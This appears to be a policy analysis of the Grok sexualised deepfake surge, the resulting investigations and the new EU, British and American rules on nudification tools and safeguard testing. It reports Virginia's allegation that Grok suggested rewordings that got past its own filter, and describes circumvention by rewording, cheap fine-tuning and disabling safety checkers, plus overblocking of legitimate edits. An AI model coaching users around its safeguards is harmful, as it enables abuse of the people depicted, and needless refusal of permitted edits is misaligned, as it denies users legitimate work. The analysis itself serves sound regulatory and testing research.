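Almost a year after the surge, none of the three main investigations had led to a published finding on whether X or xAI broke the law. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the regulator set out to examine, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service and whether it took down illegal content quickly. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had complied. If it thinks X did not, it must send X a provisional view and consider the reply before reaching a final decision.

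Ofcom's investigation found that accounts without a verified age could still reach some pornography on X, and X changed its service in response. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside the standalone Grok service because, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), the British act covers AI pictures that users share with one another on a social network, but not every chatbot that interacts only with its own user. The company still agreed to further restrictions on standalone Grok, and people with British internet addresses can no longer use it to generate, view or share pornographic images.

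The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report first. Vergnolle, who treated the case as undecided on 3 December, read X's three published annual risk reports. None mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The reports seem to have given little early warning, at least about this feature.

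In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing. He acknowledged its recent changes but called their effect unclear. California had not sued xAI by 23 November, when Virginia and Oregon became the first states to do so.

### Where people go when a large product refuses

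When an AI model refuses a request, many smaller services can still meet the demand. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, mapped 181 websites that undress people in photographs. *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (444.hu, 2026) reports that together they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, or about 220,000 per site. Someone who visited several sites may be counted more than once. An operator who uses an open-weight model doesn't need the cooperation of a large AI company.

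Undressing tools reach customers through advertising and app stores. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes a post that invites readers to see a neighbour or a girl they know without clothes, and argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. On 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on undressing tools took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. App stores are often the main way people find these apps, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Politicians are frequent targets. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) cites a study by Agora Digital Transformation, a German think tank, that linked pornographic deepfakes to fifty members of the European Parliament.

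The 40 million visitors make it clear that people refused by a large product can easily find alternatives. But the figure is an average over four months that include both the surge on X and the restrictions that followed, so it cannot show whether people moved from Grok to the undressing sites. Judging whether the restrictions achieved little because users went elsewhere would take monthly figures from before and after 14 January, and a way to tell new visitors from regular ones.

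The Grok figures are evidence to the contrary. Undressing sites already existed, but the number of pictures multiplied within days of the feature's launch and Musk's posts. Many of the people involved probably would not have searched for such a site, registered and perhaps paid. The number dropped again when X put the feature behind a subscription, even though determined users still had the app. Convenience evidently matters a great deal, so a large product's refusal can prevent harm even if it never stops the most persistent people.

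MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos until it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the rate estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok would have posted 43,000 sexualised pictures in under four hours. The comparison is uneven, because the forum's videos were sexually explicit while the Grok count includes people in swimwear. But visitors to the forum had gone looking for such material, whereas Grok posted its pictures on a general social network, where the victims' colleagues and relatives might come across them.

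### What the counts leave out

The Grok estimates were possible only because the account posted its images publicly. They exclude pictures that people made privately in the app or on the website, where the limits were weaker. Other kinds of forbidden edit are even harder to count. A cloned voice may reach only the person who answers the phone, a forged receipt goes to an employer or insurer, and a stock photograph without its watermark looks like any other. Researchers can test whether a voice-cloning product asks for the speaker's permission, or whether an editing tool will remove a watermark, but they can't estimate how often people get around these limits because there is no public collection of results to sample at random.

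Even for Grok's public account, the failure rate per request is unknown. Assuming all 3 million pictures broke a rule, the safeguards stopped only about 6% of forbidden requests if users sent 3.2 million of them, and 90% if users sent 30 million. AI Forensics examined 50,000 requests as well as its 20,000 images, but calculating a success rate would require matching each forbidden request to what Grok did with it.

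The fall in pictures after the restriction to subscribers is equally hard to interpret, because fewer people could use the feature and those who paid may have wanted different things. It doesn't show that Grok had become better at refusing. None of the samples would include false refusals either, such as a woman no longer being able to edit a beach photograph of herself after 14 January.

X has also made outside research harder. It blocked the work of AlgorithmWatch, where Marsh leads technical research. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. The court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. Conger and colleagues got their count of Grok's posts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company.

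The company's logs could settle the question if they record both requests and refusals. Ofcom has used its formal powers to gather a large amount of information from X, and it could ask for the total requests and refusals for Grok's public account. It could not use its current investigation to get the same figures for image creation in the standalone service, where the limits were weaker and the results were private.

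## What the law requires of limits and their testing

The European Commission's investigation of Grok rests on the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. The act applies to a chatbot built into X, but standalone undressing apps may fall outside it, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two prohibitions that apply to AI systems themselves to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They have applied since 2 December 2026, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

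### What the two prohibitions cover

One prohibition concerns non-consensual intimate imagery, including video and sound. It applies only to material that meets all four of its elements. The table follows the explanations in the regulation's preamble.

| Element | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A lifelike face, voice or body, even in an unrealistic setting | Cartoons and physically impossible bodies |
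| Identifiable person | A real person whom others could identify | An invented adult |
| Intimate content | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or female breasts; sexually explicit activity | Partial nudity that reveals none of these |
| No valid consent | Consent that was vague, pressured or merely assumed | Free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent |

The definition of intimate content is narrower than the public argument about Grok might suggest. A picture of a woman in a bikini usually reveals none of the listed parts, so it falls outside the ban unless it leaves the buttocks exposed. X's own rule on revealing clothing is broader. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also used a broader definition when it counted 3 million sexualised images, so many of those images would fall outside the new article, even if the person shown had objected.

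Under the EU ban, consent has to cover the particular picture, so someone who posed for an intimate photograph has not agreed to a more explicit version. The ban exempts edits to an intimate picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity, such as brightening the picture or replacing its background. Yang and colleagues left open whether an AI image editor should refuse neutral edits to harmful pictures. The EU ban doesn't require it to refuse such edits to intimate pictures of adults.

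The other prohibition covers CSAM, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It includes wholly synthetic material, so the child need not be real or identifiable. Consent is irrelevant, and the exemption for neutral edits does not apply.

Neither prohibition covers most of the other edits that developers restrict, such as forging a receipt or removing a watermark. Cloning a voice can fall under them only if the result is sexual.

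### When a provider or a user breaks the ban

The article sets different conditions for providers, who place a system on the market or put it into service, and for those who use it. A provider breaks the ban if producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article's wording from the Official Journal.

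A provider with no such purpose breaks it only if two conditions are met. The first is that the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification". The second is that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" such output, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

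An image generator is therefore not illegal merely because it can draw a nude. But the law firm Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444.hu, warns that the ban can apply to everyday image generators if users can predictably get such content from them and the safeguards are inadequate.

An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making forbidden material. For example, an advertising agency that retouches landscapes with a badly protected editor does not break the ban if the editor accidentally produces a nude.

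Article 2 of the AI Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal reasons from the duties of users, as Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten* (2026) notes. A former partner who uses an AI editor to undress a woman in her beach photograph therefore probably does not break the AI Act, although the company that supplied the editor may. Punishing him is a matter for national criminal law. Deutschlandfunk's *EU verbietet "Nudifier-Apps"* (2026) reports that the German government plans to criminalise creating such fakes without authorisation, which suggests that existing German law does not fully cover this.

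### Which safeguards are enough

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the prohibitions apply and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The draft can still change, so the regulation's preamble is the firmer guide for now. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

It lists nearly all the safeguards that developers already use: cleaning the training data, refusal training, checks on prompts, filters on outputs, restrictions on use and systems that detect abuse. It also mentions ways for people to report harmful results and have the provider act on them. A provider need not adopt every measure. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

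The provider must also allow for any foreseeable way around a safeguard that requires no significant technical modification. Rewording a request requires no technical modification, so a filter that catches only the obvious wording is unlikely to be adequate. This standard is demanding, given how much the results of the experiments on reworded requests varied.

How the regulation treats fine-tuning is much less clear, because it does not define "significant technical modification". The phrase could refer to how much the model changes or to how much skill and money the change takes. A few hundred training steps can greatly weaken a model's safeguards at little cost, which would be significant on the first reading but not on the second.

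The article and the preamble also differ on what safeguards must achieve. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, whereas under the preamble they need only "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither sets a failure rate or a method of measuring one. A provider would prefer to report the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts. Because the preamble covers foreseeable circumvention, a regulator has good grounds to ask for the rate under deliberate attack as well.

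### Three invented products

A website that promises to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph would not become legal by adding a better nudity filter, because forbidden output is its intended purpose. The preamble allows for services that make intimate pictures of consenting adults, but they need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that users tick to confirm that they have permission records only their own claim. Recorded consent of the kind Sora 2 used would be much closer to the standard, provided that it specifically covered intimate pictures.

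A general image editor with filters is a closer case. Suppose it produces a forbidden picture in 0.5% of test prompts. A user who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, though the provider might argue that such a rare result is not reproducible. If outside researchers then report a kind of rewording that works 30% of the time, the result is clearly reproducible and the provider has notice of it.

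Blocking only the exact words in the researchers' report would be a poor fix, because users could foreseeably get past the filter with similar wording. It would be much better to retrain the filter on many variations and publish a new failure rate. If the editor's own chatbot suggested the rewording, as Virginia alleges Grok did, the provider would find it very hard to defend its safeguards as adequate.

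The provider faces no fine under Article 5 for blocking too much. It could reduce its legal risk by refusing every edit of a person in swimwear, including a woman's edit of her own photograph. Safeguards need only be "reasonable" for the particular system, which limits what a regulator can demand but doesn't stop a cautious company from going further.

Open-weight models raise different problems. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights with a separate safety checker that users can switch off in the code, it would probably be unwise to rely on the checker alone, because switching it off leaves the model unchanged. The laboratory would have a better case if it had also removed explicit pictures from the training data and tested how the model behaved without the checker. Under the preamble, open-source release is relevant to what corrections are reasonable.

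*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) says that if a third party fine-tunes the model on nude photographs and publishes the result as an undressing tool, the modified system counts as a new development and the third party is liable. Köver does not name the provision, and the text added to Article 5 contains no separate rule on modified models. The conclusion is still plausible, because the third party has put a system with a forbidden purpose on the market and is therefore a provider too.

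Whether the laboratory is also liable depends on what counts as a "significant modification", which is undefined. If an afternoon of cheap fine-tuning does not count, few open-weight image models could comply, judging by how easily models recover erased concepts. If it does count, the prohibition gives laboratories little reason to make their safeguards tamper resistant. The final guidelines would be most useful if they defined the phrase.

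### Objections to the European ban

Businesses can reasonably complain that they could face large fines under a standard that nobody has yet defined precisely. Berliner Zeitung lists the meaning of "adequate" among the main open questions. The argument for a flexible standard is that a detailed one would become outdated. If a law passed in 2022 had named a specific check for image generators, providers might still be able to comply by using something as crude as Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Tying the standard to the state of the art avoids this problem, but does not justify omitting how safeguards should be tested. Regulators could specify the number of attempts, the kinds of rewording and the rule for counting a failure without naming any technology.

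Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, criticise the EU's existing framework for acting after the harm and relying on victims to find and report manipulated sexual images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in such images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which place a link to an undressing tool beside a named person's portrait or biography.

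The new ban reduces this burden because a regulator can act against a tool before anyone has used it on a victim. Organisations can also complain, so a woman does not have to submit her own images to start a case. But the ban applies to AI systems and may not cover a gateway site that only links to one. Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to extend to these sites, and they want search engines to remove all results for a domain once the authorities have seized it. They found 26 politicians whose names still appeared in search results for domains that had been taken down.

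Reporting to platforms will still matter, but Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls it laborious and often ineffective, according to Wiedeking's *Wie die EU gegen KI-Nacktbilder vorgeht*. She wants a central place for victims to turn to. Germany's justice ministry plans a procedure to help victims find out who is behind an illegal post, and neither of the new prohibitions provides one.

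Even supporters of a ban disagree about its effect on open-weight models. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for a ban on AI that people can use to create sexual deepfakes, including general tools such as face-swapping apps. According to Köver, the organisation also warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, because this would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The regulation partly addresses this concern by limiting a provider's responsibility to foreseeable results and reasonable corrections. This leaves a gap in protection, because a person can modify a model at home and use it privately. Berliner Zeitung reports that it is still unclear how authorities would deal with models installed on users' own machines.

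National authorities may also be unready. According to the regulation itself, there have been delays in setting up national oversight of the AI Act. Germany's implementing law came into force only on 29 July 2026, about four months before the ban took effect. It made the Federal Network Agency responsible for oversight, and the agency gets just over 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Those staff have to supervise far more than undressing tools.

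Not every case depends on them. The EU's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, and the Commission has powers over AI tools embedded in the largest platforms. Individuals and organisations can also go directly to court. These routes help most against large companies with offices and assets in Europe, and less against an anonymous operator abroad. In those cases, app stores, payment services and search engines may be easier to act against than the tool itself.

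The larger cases could be slow too. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it intends to act. For a tool embedded in a very large platform, the assessment begins with the platform's own risk reports under the Digital Services Act. X's published reports did not mention Grok as a risk, so investigators will sometimes have to look well beyond such reports.

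### British and American rules

Britain has made it a crime to make or supply certain tools for generating fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on the relevant law, sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A "purported" intimate image is one that appears to be a genuine photograph or film of someone. The main target seems to be tools like the undressing website in the example above. The British offence leads to a police investigation of the people behind a tool, whereas the European ban works mainly through product regulators and fines.

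The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove these images after a valid request from the person shown. It doesn't require an image editor to refuse any request.

| | EU prohibitions | British generator offence | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
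| Main target | AI systems and those who provide or use them | People who make or supply generators | People who publish images, and platforms that host them |
| Can apply before an image exists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main enforcers | National regulators and the AI Office | Police | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |

A platform can remove an image without knowing which model produced it, so removal works equally well for images from an open-weight model that no developer controls. A fixed removal deadline is also much easier to enforce than a requirement for adequate safeguards. Shultz and colleagues report that the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

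But at the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for Grok, 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok's account could post about 547,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first one. Removal also does little about a picture that someone makes in a private app and sends directly to the victim's colleagues. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports that the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen argued on the day the ban took effect that removing content after the harm is nowhere near enough. She is right about harm that happens within hours, but a ban on tools does not delete the images already in circulation, so the two approaches complement each other.

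### When testing may itself be a crime

Under the preamble, safeguards against CSAM must demonstrably work. The most direct test is to ask the system for such material many times and count the failures, but each failure creates an image that may be illegal to make or possess. A developer therefore can't show that its limit works without risking a criminal offence.

The EU regulation only partly addresses the problem. Its prohibition on CSAM does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a lawful reason for the act. The preamble gives the example of legitimate red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) done to assess compliance with the ban. But the defence depends on each member state's law, and the preamble also states that the prohibitions do not prevent prosecution under criminal law. A developer with laboratories in two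 member states could therefore need separate legal advice in each before running the same test.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM. The plan also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Authorisation would give testers legal certainty and let the government set rules for security, the destruction of images and staff welfare. It would not by itself require developers to test their models. If few organisations qualified, a developer that updates its model every month might have to release some versions untested.

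American federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor in sexual conduct, or if someone has altered it to show an identifiable minor that way. At the end of 2025, the law had no general exception for safety testing. Someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a defence to possession. This is a poor basis for a test, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 58% chance of producing three or more images in 300 independent attempts. The defence also probably would not protect someone who set out to produce them.

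Developers can look for indirect evidence instead. They can send written requests to an input filter that is disconnected from the generator, so no picture results. They can also check separately whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it generates children in ordinary scenes. A model that reliably fails at adult nudity is less likely to produce sexual images of children. To test how well a filter judges age, developers can run it on harmless pictures of clothed adults and teenagers and record how often it is wrong.

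Each method leaves part of the system untested. Testing the filter on written requests does not show what the generator would draw if the filter failed, and testing a model's abilities separately does not show how often it combines them. The output classifier is the hardest layer to test this way, because it has to recognise images that the developer must not create. Child-protection organisations with legal authority to hold known material can test the classifier on their own premises and return only the scores. But a new editing model may produce material that looks different from most of the images in their collections.
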